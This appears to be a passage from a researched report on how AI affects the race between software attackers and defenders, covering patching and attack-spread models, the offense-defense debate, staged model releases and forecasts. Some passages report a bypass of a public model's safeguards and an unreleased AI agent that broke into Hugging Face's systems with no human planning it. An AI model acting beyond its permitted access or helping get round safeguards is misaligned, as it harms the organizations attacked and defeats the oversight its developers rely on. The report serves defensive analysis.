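This formula assumes that invalid reports take none of the team's time, because *A* counts only valid ones. Maintainers have found that checking them does take time. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), AI bug reports to open-source projects were mostly unwanted "slop" until a few months before it was published, and they were easy to produce but slow and laborious to check.

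The other effect is faster exploit writing. Attackers can use a flaw for as long as it takes to fix, minus the time it takes to write an exploit. If the fix takes 60 days and the exploit takes 50, they can use the flaw for 10 days. If AI lets them write the exploit five times faster and the fix still takes 60 days, they can use it for 50.

### From one system to a network

The rest of Faghani's model describes how an intruder spreads through an organization. Each link between two systems has a strength from 0 to 1, and strong links include shared administrator passwords and unrestricted network access. Segmentation, which means putting barriers between systems, weakens the links. A system with *B* open flaws lets the intruder in with a susceptibility of

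susceptibility = 1 − e^(−zB)

where *z* sets how much each flaw matters. Faghani proves that a small intrusion dies out if defenders clean up compromised systems faster than each one infects others. In general this requires the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of all the links. In the simple case where every system has the same number of links and the same backlog, an intrusion dies out if

links × strength × (1 − segmentation) × susceptibility < cleanup rate

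To test the full model, Faghani simulated 260 connected systems over 70 time steps, varying the speed of discovery from one to ten times normal. In all three network layouts, faster discovery led to larger backlogs and more compromised systems. The damage was worse in networks with short paths or highly connected hubs than in random ones.

Faghani then compared defenses in a network with hubs, at eight times the normal discovery speed. The table gives averages over 32 runs. The risk column shows the share of systems compromised at the end, weighted by their importance.

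| Defense | Open flaws per system | Risk | Steps until 20% of the network fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links weakened by 60% | 0.88 | 0.83 | 1.8 |
| Repair capacity doubled | 0.33 | 0.66 | 2.4 |
| Both | 0.34 | 0.62 | 2.4 |

The paper's abstract suggests that segmentation can help more than faster repair in networks with hubs, but in this table faster repair helped considerably more. The equations suggest why. The simulation set *z* to 0.55, so reducing open flaws from 0.88 to 0.33 cuts an average system's susceptibility by 57%, from about 0.38 to 0.17. That slows the intruder's spread about as much as weakening every link by 60%. Unlike segmentation, repair also prevents some of the first break-ins.

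Even with both defenses, a fifth of the network was compromised within three of the 70 steps, so these settings describe an organization with almost no chance of defending itself. Because all the inputs are invented, Faghani presents the results as a check on how the model behaves rather than as estimates of real risk.

### When attackers multiply

Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, model how many times attackers exploit a flaw between the day it enters the code and the day it is patched. In this model, hidden flaws are dangerous because attackers search for them too. Once attackers find a flaw, each attacker attracts others, for example by sharing an exploit. Each attacker eventually exploits the flaw once and leaves.

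The table defines the quantities and gives the paper's example, in which AI doubles the abilities of both sides. Every quantity except the one in the last row is a rate per unit of time.

| Quantity | Baseline | Both sides doubled |
|---|---|---|
| *a*: rate at which each attacker attracts another | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| *q*: rate at which each attacker exploits the flaw and leaves | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| *g* = *a* − *q*: attacker growth | 0.15 | 0.55 |
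| *j*: rate at which attackers arrive independently | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| *d*: rate at which defenders find each flaw | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| *c*: new flaws | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| *p*: patches the team can complete | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| *s* = *p* − *c*: spare patching rate | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Expected exploits per flaw | 34 | Unbounded |

The spare rate matters because flaws wait in line. In the baseline, a patch takes one unit of time to write, but a newly found flaw takes an average of 1/*s*, or five units, to get through the queue. When the team doubles its speed, the average falls to 0.83 units, a sixth of the baseline.

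After time *t*, the expected number of attackers working on an unpatched flaw is

attackers = (j/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Meanwhile, the share of flaws still unpatched eventually shrinks like e^(−dt) or e^(−st), whichever is slower. To get the expected number of exploits, Cosandal and colleagues multiply the attackers by *q*, weight the result by the chance that the flaw is still unpatched, and add it up over time. The sum is finite only if the unpatched share shrinks faster than the attackers multiply, which requires

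g < d and g < s

Put differently, the number of attackers on a flaw must take longer to double than defenders take to find half of the flaws, and longer than half of the found flaws take to get through the patching queue. When both conditions hold, the paper's formula simplifies to

exploits per flaw = jq × (d² + ds + s² − g(d + s)) / (ds(d − g)(s − g))

The baseline values give an expected number of 34. This is large because attacker growth, at 0.15, is only slightly below discovery (0.25) and spare patching (0.20), so *d* − *g* and *s* − *g* are small. After both sides double, spare patching is 1.20, far above attacker growth of 0.55. But discovery, at 0.50, is now below attacker growth, so the expected number has no limit.

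Only the average is unbounded. Most flaws are still patched after few or no exploits, but a few stay hidden so long that the number of attackers becomes enormous, and these raise the average without limit. In reality the number of machines to attack sets a limit, so the result is better read as a warning that a few long-lived flaws would cause most of the damage.

### How much the example depends on its assumptions

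Doubling AI on both sides raises attacker growth almost fourfold, from 0.15 to 0.55, because the rate at which attackers attract others doubles while the rate at which they leave, *q*, stays at 0.25. If AI also doubled *q*, growth would be 0.30, and the formula would give 6.6 exploits per flaw, fewer than in the baseline. If every rate in the table doubled, including the arrival of new flaws, the answer would still be 34, because the same events would happen twice as fast.

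Cosandal and colleagues prove that if defenders' total effort, *d* + *p*, is fixed, exploits are fewest when *d* equals *s*. In the case where attackers' abilities double, the total is 2.5, so the best division is 0.85 for discovery and 1.65 for patching. This leaves 0.85 spare and would limit attackers to 3.8 exploits per flaw. The proof assumes that a unit of discovery takes the same resources as a unit of patching, but a real team can't shift effort between the two so easily.

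The weakest assumption is that attackers multiply exponentially. Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues studied break-ins from the 1990s and found that the total grew only with the square root of time. Verizon also found that attackers tend to lose interest in a flaw. Cosandal and colleagues therefore offer a second version of their model, in which each attacker attracts fewer others as time passes. In that version, the expected number of exploits can be large but is always finite, so there is no sudden threshold.

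Attackers in the model also exploit a flaw only once. Strangely, this means faster exploitation can reduce the total, because attackers leave before they attract others. The paper cites the PaperCut campaign as motivation, but the campaign's operator used the same flaws against hundreds of installations, so the model leaves out the main advantage AI gave that attacker. Cosandal and colleagues checked their formulas against simulations of at least a million flaws, which confirms the algebra but not these assumptions.

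### When defensive resources are fixed

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models defenders with a fixed patching capacity and attackers with no such limit, whose successes rise in proportion to the number of open flaws. A flaw leaves the queue of open flaws when someone patches it or when an attacker first exploits it.

Small changes in capacity can therefore matter a great deal. With 100 new flaws per unit of time and a capacity of 100 patches, attackers exploit 6.79 flaws per unit of time. Doubling the capacity cuts that to 0.29.

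In another example, Yun and colleagues report 2.06 exploits when five flaws arrive per unit of time and defenders can patch 2.5. If AI multiplies the arrival of flaws, exploitation and patching by four, exploits also rise fourfold, to 8.24, because four times as many flaws arrive, though each is no more likely to be exploited than before. If only the attackers' side speeds up and patching stays at 2.5, exploits rise more than sixfold, to 13.23.

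These figures are probably a little low. In a steady state every flaw that arrives must also leave, so

exploits = arrivals − patches

If five flaws arrive and defenders patch at most 2.5, attackers must exploit at least 2.5. That minimum rises to 10 when both sides speed up and to 17.5 when only the attackers do. The conclusion is the same, but the increase when defenders don't speed up is sevenfold rather than sixfold.

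Yun and colleagues also fitted the queue to 4,410 flaws that Google's OSS-Fuzz found in 260 open-source projects between 2016 and 2024. Very long patching delays were much more common than simple queueing models assume. This undermines the condition *g* < *s*, which relies on such delays being extremely rare. If patching times have the slowly declining tail that Yun and colleagues estimate, any steady exponential growth in attackers makes the expected number of exploits unbounded, however short the average patching time is.

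The researchers then trained a program to decide when to spend the patching effort. With the same total effort as before, it cut the average number of open flaws from 268 to 147, a 45% reduction. This assumes that effort saved in a quiet month is available in a busy one, which may be true of a company's budget but not of volunteers' free time. The researchers also report reductions of more than 90%, but in that test the program could complete up to one patch every six minutes, over 100 times the average rate at which flaws arrived.

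### Why the models name different bottlenecks

Each model can find a bottleneck only among the steps it includes.

| Model | When the clock starts | Flaws defenders haven't found | What limits defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lohn and Jackson, patching race | Disclosure | Left out | Installing patches |
| Faghani | Introduction of the flaw | Harmless | Repair capacity and links between systems |
| Cosandal and colleagues | Introduction of the flaw | Dangerous | The slower of discovery and spare patching |
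| Yun and colleagues | Entry into the queue | Left out, if flaws enter when found | Total patching capacity |

Discovery can't be the bottleneck in Lohn and Jackson's model, where everyone already knows about the flaw, or in Faghani's, where hidden flaws do no harm. Installation can't be the bottleneck in the model by Cosandal and colleagues, which treats a flaw as gone once someone completes the patch. Its patching rate would have to include the long delays in installing patches on servers and in factories, and spare patching capacity would then look much worse for such systems.

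Each model can therefore be right about different software. A browser that updates itself installs fixes with little delay, so it benefits most when defenders find flaws before attackers do. A volunteer project with hundreds of unread reports needs more capacity to repair flaws. A factory that patches once a year gains little from faster discovery or repair until someone installs the fixes.

### What researchers have measured

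The repair rate is the best-measured input. Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, estimated it for a large logistics company using only the dates its security tickets opened and closed. They found the number of staff and daily output that best reproduced the observed queue, then compared these estimates with the company's records.

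| Period | Staff, estimated | Staff, recorded | Tickets per day, estimated | Tickets per day, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to October 2019 | 129 | 120 | 33.7 | 33.1 |
| October 2019 to April 2020 | 107 | 106 | 32.9 | 23.6 |
| April 2020 to early 2025 | 107 | 103 | 13.9 | 15.4 |

The paper reports a typical error of 4% to 9%. Most of the errors in the table fall in that range, but the estimate of output during the short middle period was 39% too high. Many of the tickets were ordinary help requests or alerts, not software flaws.

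Falling output doesn't necessarily mean the company became less capable. Incoming tickets dropped from about 200 a week to about 100 over the same years, and a team that keeps up with its work can't close more tickets than arrive. When a team has spare time, its output reflects how busy it was and doesn't measure how much it could do in an emergency.

That difference can be large, as Firefox shows. Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month through 2025, according to figures reported by the programmer Willison. After it started using better AI models, it fixed 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April. At 30 a month, April's fixes would have taken about 14 months, so a model that took the 2025 rate as Mozilla's limit would have predicted a large backlog. Mozilla has paid staff and may not be able to keep up that pace, but its record suggests that *m* can rise with *k* when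 an organization makes fixing bugs a priority.

Models with fixed capacity seem to fit open-source projects as a group better, since maintainers were receiving 149 of Anthropic's findings a week and patching about 23. Etcibasi and colleagues found that patching capacity in the OSS-Fuzz data varied almost ninefold over time, although the estimated number of people fixing flaws hardly changed. Using a single average for capacity would hide that variation.

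The share of valid findings, *v*, depends on who judges them. Anthropic's outside reviewers confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, while curl's maintainers accepted 5 of 45 (11%) as vulnerabilities. In the illustration above, a share of 94% would mean about 15 valid findings a week in the long run, which is more than the team could fix, while 11% would mean fewer than two.

Researchers have barely measured the attackers' side. The OSS-Fuzz data contain no attacks, so neither Yun and colleagues nor Etcibasi and colleagues could estimate how quickly attackers exploit open flaws. Nobody has published a value for *g* that covers many flaws, and Cosandal and colleagues use invented values in their examples. Faghani suggests that an organization could estimate the effect of its backlog by comparing past backlogs with incidents and near misses. Decoy servers could help researchers estimate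 *g* because they record how many separate attackers try a flaw each day after its disclosure, but they would miss attackers who use a flaw quietly against a few chosen targets.

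## Whether attackers or defenders benefit first

Nobody has measured how quickly the number of attackers grows, so the models can't show whether attackers or defenders will benefit from AI first. People who disagree about this agree on more than their headlines suggest, because many of them are discussing different periods and targets.

### Danger first, safety later

Anthropic expects a dangerous period followed by a safer one. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with fuzzers, which people feared would help attackers find more flaws. Fuzzers did help attackers, but they are now a standard tool of defense. The researchers think AI will follow the same path, because defenders will eventually use it to fix flaws before new code ships. In the short term, they say, attackers could gain more if developers release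 models carelessly, and the transition may be rough even with careful releases. An earlier Anthropic draft, which leaked by accident, warned more bluntly of coming models that would "far outpace the efforts of defenders," according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

The comparison with fuzzers is weak because AI models can now write exploits as well as find flaws. A fuzzer finds a crash, but a person must write the exploit, and until early 2026 AI models had much the same limit. Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding and fixing flaws, but when Anthropic asked it to exploit flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic repeated the test, which did not include the browser's sandbox, with Mythos Preview, and that model produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked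 Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning. AI therefore helped mainly with finding and fixing flaws for only a short period.

Carlini and colleagues give no date for the end of the dangerous period, which makes their forecast hard to test. Anthropic sells these models, so it has a financial interest in people believing that they will eventually make software safer.

### Why attackers might gain first

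*Tipping the Scales* (CNAS, 2025) gives three reasons why AI could come to favor attackers, although CNAS believes AI had helped defenders more until then. First, the best models are getting more expensive to run, which hurts defenders more because they have to protect everything, while an attacker can pick one target. Second, AI may soon carry out whole attacks without human help. Third, attackers who don't mind collateral damage lose less when an unreliable system makes a mistake.

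Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 for a thousand runs. At that rate, a company that relies on 500 programs of similar size would pay about $10 million to search them all, while an attacker could search one for $20,000. But if 500 companies use the same programs and split the cost, each would pay about $20,000. The argument that defenders must spend more than attackers is therefore weak for widely used software. It is stronger for a company's own network, because no other company can check its passwords and firewall settings.

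Tolerance for mistakes may matter more. An attacker's AI agent that fails on 99 of every 100 targets still breaks into about 100 out of 10,000, which may be enough for a criminal. A defensive agent that makes one harmful mistake in every 100 changes would cause about 100 outages over 10,000 changes, and most companies would switch it off long before then. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also argues that attackers need only a small success rate to profit when each attempt is cheap.

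Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, adds in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) that attackers can easily tell whether an exploit has worked. Defenders often have no such signal, and they work on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off remote access for a whole company. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon concludes that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way."

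Montenegro (2026), in *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*, applies this to how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task thousands of times and a program rewards each success. That works well for attacks, since a script can check whether an exploit ran. Defense is harder to reward because a network may have avoided a break-in only by luck, so no script can check that it is safe. Montenegro, an industry analyst, thinks this gap comes from the nature of the two tasks, so more capable models will widen it about as often as they narrow it. The exception would be a different kind of model that can reason about how a system behaves and verify it, which might give defenders the easy test they lack.

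This argument applies better to running a network than to fixing code. A compiler can reject unsafe Rust, a proof checker can reject a bad proof, and a developer can rerun an exploit against a patch, although rerunning the exploit misses some bad patches. Montenegro accepts part of this and expects defenders to move toward measures they can check, such as blocking routes between systems or replacing passwords with passkeys, which phishing can't steal.

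Some defensive actions are also easy to undo. The NCSC advises organizations to judge automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By those standards, a company could safely let an agent disconnect one suspicious laptop long before letting it rewrite the firewall rules. Attackers also take a risk with each failed attempt, since it may set off an alarm. But an alarm helps only if someone responds quickly, and the Dutch institute attacked in September did not.

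### Why defenders might gain first

Defenders control the software that attackers want to break into, so they can search it for vulnerabilities before release. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, adds that defenders greatly outnumber attackers and have far more AI processors. He also thinks defenders have more to gain from AI, because a skilled, well-funded team can already get into almost any organization. Better tools add little to what such a team can do, while defenders who are losing have a strong reason to adopt AI quickly.

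A fix can also help far more people than an exploit harms. Once a developer removes a flaw from a browser, no attacker can use it against anyone who has updated. For example, five of the six teams due to attack Firefox at Pwn2Own withdrew after a last-minute patch.

Each of these advantages has limits. Attackers can read open-source code too, and Mythos Preview could find flaws in closed programs by reverse-engineering them. Defenders as a group have more processors, but the volunteer who maintains a small library may have almost none. AI may add little to an expert team, but it greatly helps people like the Anthropic engineers who had never trained in security. Trailing-edge organizations, which used to be too much trouble to attack, have more to fear from untrained attackers using AI than from experts.

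### Why the effect may be modest so far

VulnCheck's Garrity found no surge in exploited flaws in early 2026 and called the danger overhyped relative to the evidence. Martin wrote in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks. Saxe points out that AI has been able to write convincing phishing messages for years, yet attackers still haven't transformed how they work.

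One reply is that investigators often discover attacks late. Another is that Google, which counts fewer but more serious flaws, did find an increase. A deeper problem with using the past as a guide is that AI could remove what limited earlier attacks, which CNAS thinks was human labor. Many experts expected cyberattacks to play a decisive part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but they played a modest one. Someone skeptical about AI could cite this as another false alarm. CNAS draws the opposite lesson, because a sophisticated attack at the time took months of planning and thousands of hours of work.

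Attackers may still be learning to use the AI models they already have. The PaperCut operator broke into hundreds of systems with a DeepSeek model and no novel technique, so others could do the same without better AI.

### Schneier's scenarios

Bruce Schneier has described both a bad outcome and a good one. In October 2025, in Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron warned of a possible "singularity event for cyber attackers," in which attacks speed up beyond anyone's ability to respond. They also sketched four phases through which defenders might catch up:

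1. Researchers use AI to find flaws faster.
2. Companies turn that research into a routine operation, which the essay calls VulnOps.
3. Developers build discovery and repair into the way they write software, so that they fix most flaws before release.
4. Organizations find and patch flaws in the software they run without waiting for the vendor, which creates a "self-healing network."

By late 2026, large companies such as Microsoft and Mozilla had reached the second phase and were working on the third. The fourth needs legal changes as well as better AI. Vendors now control when patches come out, and the law would have to settle who is responsible if a customer's AI breaks a vendor's program while patching it.

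Schneier's April 2026 essay in CSO sets out five unknowns that will decide the contest. The evidence since then bears on them unevenly.

| Unknown | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can AI find flaws without source code? | Yes, in several cases, including the Danfoss controllers |
| Will AI learn to write secure code? | No good measurements of flaws per line |
| How fast can AI write reliable fixes, and how fast will customers install them? | Drafting is fast, but review and installation are still slow |
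| How plentiful and how hard to find are the remaining flaws, and how well do attackers coordinate? | Minor flaws look plentiful in curl and serious ones rare, but other projects may differ |
| Can attackers manipulate the AI systems that defend a network? | Unresolved, and Schneier doubts that anyone will fully solve it |

Schneier expects new software to favor defenders and old software without a security team to favor attackers. For the old software, he suggests AI that inspects incoming traffic and blocks attacks before they reach its flaws. Even if defenders win on software, he expects attackers to target people instead, by stealing passwords or impersonating colleagues.

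### Why Lohn gives no single answer

*Tipping the Scales* and Schneier's essays each describe a few ways the balance could shift. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) tried to collect all the prominent ones. Lohn gathered nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, nine that defenders do, and 48 other claims about what makes cyber conflict distinctive, then considered how AI might change each one. The review found 44 likely effects, some helping attackers and some helping defenders, and Lohn concluded that cyber conflict is too varied for one answer.

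It is hard to tell whether attackers or defenders benefit first, partly because the "balance" between them can refer to how tempting it is to attack, how much each side spends, how much damage attacks do or how much inconvenience defenders put up with. Spending alone is a poor guide because published estimates of what an attack costs differ by a factor of a million.

The two lists also include the seemingly contradictory claims that an attacker needs only one success and that an attacker has to get through every defense. Both can be true of the same attack. One weak password may be enough to enter a network, but the intruder then has to pass each barrier between that first machine and the data.

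Who benefits first also depends on the kind of operation. A ransomware gang can attack thousands of companies and extort whichever ones it gets into, so an error-prone AI agent suits it well. A spy who wants documents from one ministry can't switch to an easier target, and a single clumsy attempt may reveal the whole operation. The case that attackers gain first rests largely on their tolerance for mistakes, so it applies much more to the gang than to the spy. Someone who only wants to cause disruption, as in the supermarket attacks, needs neither secrecy nor a particular victim.

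CSET, the Georgetown University research center where Lohn works, says defenders would gain more than attackers if AI could reliably do the tasks that now overwhelm them and if they could keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. Because defenders design their own networks, they could then design them to slow attackers down. CSET warns that AI could also make defense harder, for example if companies remove manual controls that would have kept a service running during an attack.

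### Where the positions really disagree

Much of the dispute disappears once each position's time scale and targets are clear.

| Position | Period | Main target | What counts as defenders being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Long run, after a bad transition | Widely used software | Developers fix flaws before release |
| CNAS and Chismon | The next few years | Live networks | AI can defend a network safely with little supervision |
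| Saxe | Now and later | Software and systems that defenders control | Defenders find and fix flaws before attackers use them |
| VulnCheck | Early 2026 | Flaws with evidence of attacks | Attacks don't surge |

These could all be right. AI could leave browsers safer within a year, make company networks harder to defend for several years, and still have had little effect on the number of exploited flaws by mid-2026.

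The last column also hides a difference in whether a fix counts before anyone installs it. This hardly matters for Firefox, because most users get the update within days. Danfoss had released fixes for its refrigeration controllers long before the French attacks, but most of the French panels lacked at least one of them. Defenders were 14 months ahead if fixes count from release, but that lead did not protect a supermarket whose food spoiled.

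Anthropic expects better models to favor defenders in the end, but Montenegro expects the advantage in testing to stay with attackers unless a different kind of model appears. The evidence supports Anthropic's view for code that its owner can test, rewrite and update. For running a network, the evidence is closer to Montenegro's view because, according to Chismon, making autonomous defense safe was still an unsolved problem in September 2026.

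### Giving defenders the best models first

AI developers can influence who benefits first by choosing who gets a model and when. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations under Project Glasswing instead of releasing it publicly. In its announcement, Anthropic said it wanted to give defenders "a durable advantage."

On 2 June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it predicted that many other AI developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. It also said it knew of no developer with safeguards strong enough for a general release.

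One week later, Anthropic released such a model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. The launch on 9 June came 63 days after Glasswing began, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). When a user asks about certain risky subjects, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes affected harmless requests. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, only to selected defenders. Anthropic did the same in September, releasing Fable 5.1 to the public and limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

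In August Anthropic tried a third approach. Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest patches, but can't instruct the model directly. Anthropic reasons that someone who receives only a patch or an alert has much less chance to misuse the model. Some risk remains because a suggested patch shows where the flaw is, though the user would still need some other tool to turn that into an attack.

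In August, OpenAI split its Daybreak security project into a Blue tier, for users doing tasks such as reviewing code and checking patches, and a Red tier, for users doing authorized research that includes testing exploits. Montenegro reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber model completed about 95% of advanced offensive tasks, compared with 2% or less for standard models. Most of that gap probably comes from standard models refusing the tasks, since TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes the new model as more willing to do authorized work.

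Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find flaws and develop fixes while staying within the limits a researcher sets. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI first offered it only to a few approved customers because of the danger of misuse.

### How much the extra time achieves

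The benefit of early access to a model depends on what defenders fix before attackers get a similar one. Mozilla fixed hundreds of Firefox flaws in that time, but open-source maintainers as a group fixed a far smaller share of the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

Maintainers averaged about 23 patches a week between May and November. At that pace, one more month of restricted access would mean about 100 more fixes, or roughly 2% of the reported flaws still open in November. Companies that own their code can do much more in a month, but many didn't need the restricted model. Customers of Anthropic's scanning tool fixed flaws quickly with a weaker model that was already on sale. Carlini and colleagues had similarly said in April that many organizations could find hundreds of flaws with public models.

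Restricted access also leaves most defenders out. ABI Research objects that it strengthens companies that are already dominant, and that Glasswing at first largely excluded governments, which write the security standards. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations will need the best tools, but Glasswing had about 200 partners after the June expansion. The program reaches further than that number suggests, because many partners make software that others depend on. Anthropic estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

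Hospitals and water utilities need staff and training as well as access to an AI model to defend their systems. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and technical support for essential services. This could help them install patches, which early access for software makers does little to help with, but it won't provide updates for controllers that manufacturers no longer support.

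### Whether the capability spreads anyway

Saxe thinks restricting access to AI models will fail because open-weight models are only months behind, attackers can remove their safeguards, and few attackers will rely on a closed model whose developer can watch and block them. He would therefore make the best closed models widely available, with monitoring, so that defenders can use them at once. The PaperCut operator's choice of a DeepSeek model fits his claim that few attackers will rely on closed models, but the Chinese state group that used Anthropic's closed model against about 30 organizations in 2025 is a counterexample.

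He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models, which would give attackers and defenders the same capability on the same day. He accepts that this helps attackers, but worries more about Chinese models running commands on most servers. His argument is about who controls the supply of AI and doesn't show that defenders would gain first.

Another objection is that restricting a model misses much of what makes an AI system dangerous. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), Riegler, Schwall and colleagues put a very small model into a system with handwritten rules and testing tools, and the system found all nine planted flaws. Without the handwritten parts, the model couldn't trigger any of them. They also cite a project in which an open-weight model, with automatically improved tools, found ten unknown flaws in a major browser. The project used 192 processors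 for seven days, so a hobbyist couldn't yet do this. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) likewise treats the whole system as the source of risk, though the consultancy has an interest in selling defenses against it.

The model still matters even with better tools. When Anthropic repeated its Firefox test with a new model, successes rose from 2 to 181. Riegler and colleagues themselves call restrictions on models necessary but insufficient, and want whoever builds the surrounding system to assess what that system can do.

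Safeguarding public models is harder, because the same request can serve attack or defense. A US order made Anthropic disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, after a report that someone had bypassed the safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the method was mostly to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were simple and that other public models could find them too. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after its researchers tested the safeguards and judged them extremely strong. Anthropic has since proposed a scale that scores such a bypass at zero if a public tool can do the same job about as quickly.

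Limiting customers' access to a model also doesn't reduce the risk from the developer's own tests. In July an AI agent broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later traced the attack to one of its unreleased models. Hugging Face's defenders analyzed more than 17,000 recorded actions from the attack using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone could download.

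Zhuo and colleagues accept that the capability will spread and want defenders to build attacking agents of their own. They would confine these agents to audited simulated networks and use the findings to train defense-only agents. Defenders would still need a head start, because predicting attacks is of little use after they have happened. Montenegro suggests that staged access stops being worthwhile when open-weight models come within weeks of the best closed ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were still 6 to 7 months behind.

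## Published forecasts and a worked comparison

Some predictions about AI and hacking are now old enough to check. Forecasters mostly underestimated how quickly AI would learn to find flaws and break into systems, but those who gave low odds of a disaster by a set date were right.

### Official assessments

NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, uses the British government's standard phrases for probability. "Unlikely" means 25–35%, "realistic possibility" means 40–50%, "highly likely" means 80–90% and "almost certain" means at least 95%.

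| NCSC's judgment for the period to 2027 | Probability | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps attackers exploit known flaws, so attacks on unpatched systems rise | Almost certain | Probably right, since Google's figures suggest that attackers used patched flaws at twice the 2025 rate |
| AI makes intrusions more common and more harmful, mainly by improving existing techniques | Highly likely | Fits the PaperCut campaign |
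| A gap opens between systems that keep pace and many that don't | Almost certain | Right, as browsers and refrigeration controllers show |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defenses lag | Realistic possibility | No agreed measure |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | Probably happened |

NCSC expected that skilled human attackers would have to stay involved. But Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* reports AISI's finding that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated company network, which would take experts several days. The title refers to the July 2026 break-in, which no human attacker had planned. One such miss doesn't discredit NCSC's assessment, because events with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten.

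In an earlier assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), the NCSC predicted that over the next two years AI would help mostly with phishing and other deception, and would give skilled attackers "minimal uplift" in moving through a network after a break-in. It correctly judged that more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. But in September 2025 the Chinese state group that misused Anthropic's model had AI do 80–90% of the work of its spying campaign, so AI had begun helping with the later stages of an attack before the two years were up.

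In *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, Koch (2026) makes forecasts for three periods, counted from May 2026, but gives no probabilities. Koch expects better phishing and faster use of published flaws in the first six months, then semi-autonomous scouting of targets and help with combining exploits within 18 months. After 18 months, Koch expects criminals to buy ready-made AI attack tools, many more attackers to run multi-step campaigns, and skilled groups to use AI to develop exploits.

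Some of what Koch forecast for the last period happened early. The PaperCut operator's agents ran a multi-step campaign about four months after the forecast, and Google announced the AI-built zero-day the month Koch was writing. Other forecasts are also behind events. *AI Could Find Flaws Faster Than IT Can Patch in 2027* (Lojo, 2026) predicts something that had already happened at Microsoft in May 2026.

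### Forecasts of AI's hacking skill

Forecasts of test scores are easier to check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checks forecasts from a survey of 421 people, most of whom had worked on or studied AI. The median forecast for Cybench, a set of 40 problems from professional hacking competitions, was that the best score would rise from 35% to 62% by the end of 2025, but it reached 82%. Their forecasts were closer on the other four benchmarks, which covered coding, mathematics, AI research and general computer use.

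Some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores that might attract scrutiny. Half the group expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, so even people who were very optimistic about AI progress underestimated its hacking ability.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) did better by fitting a curve to past scores. It forecast that the best internal models would reach 80% on Cybench by December 2025, though with up to ten attempts per problem. For December 2026, it forecast that AI would complete half of the hacking tasks that take a team of five top professionals five hours, or about 25 hours of work in total. Mythos Preview was already finishing AISI's 20-hour simulated attack more often than not in the spring, so the 2026 forecast looks about right or slightly slow.

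Dean's later figures rise from 24 team-hours in April 2027 to 200,000 in December 2027. They assume that AI takes over AI research, and are much harder to believe without that assumption. Dean also tentatively expected a balance that favors defense to emerge through 2028. That judgment concerned American and Chinese AI projects sabotaging each other from heavily guarded sites, so it provides little evidence about ordinary systems such as a school's print server.

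Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, asked when AI would make "elite exploits" widely available. Such an exploit spreads without user action, runs code with high privileges and works against widely used software. They counted these exploits as widely available once AI would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers build one in three months of full-time work. The median expert expected this in 2031 and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) in 2029.

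The survey ended in January 2026, three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Halstead and Righetti now call both forecast dates conservative. They think an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview, without safeguards, might already meet the threshold.

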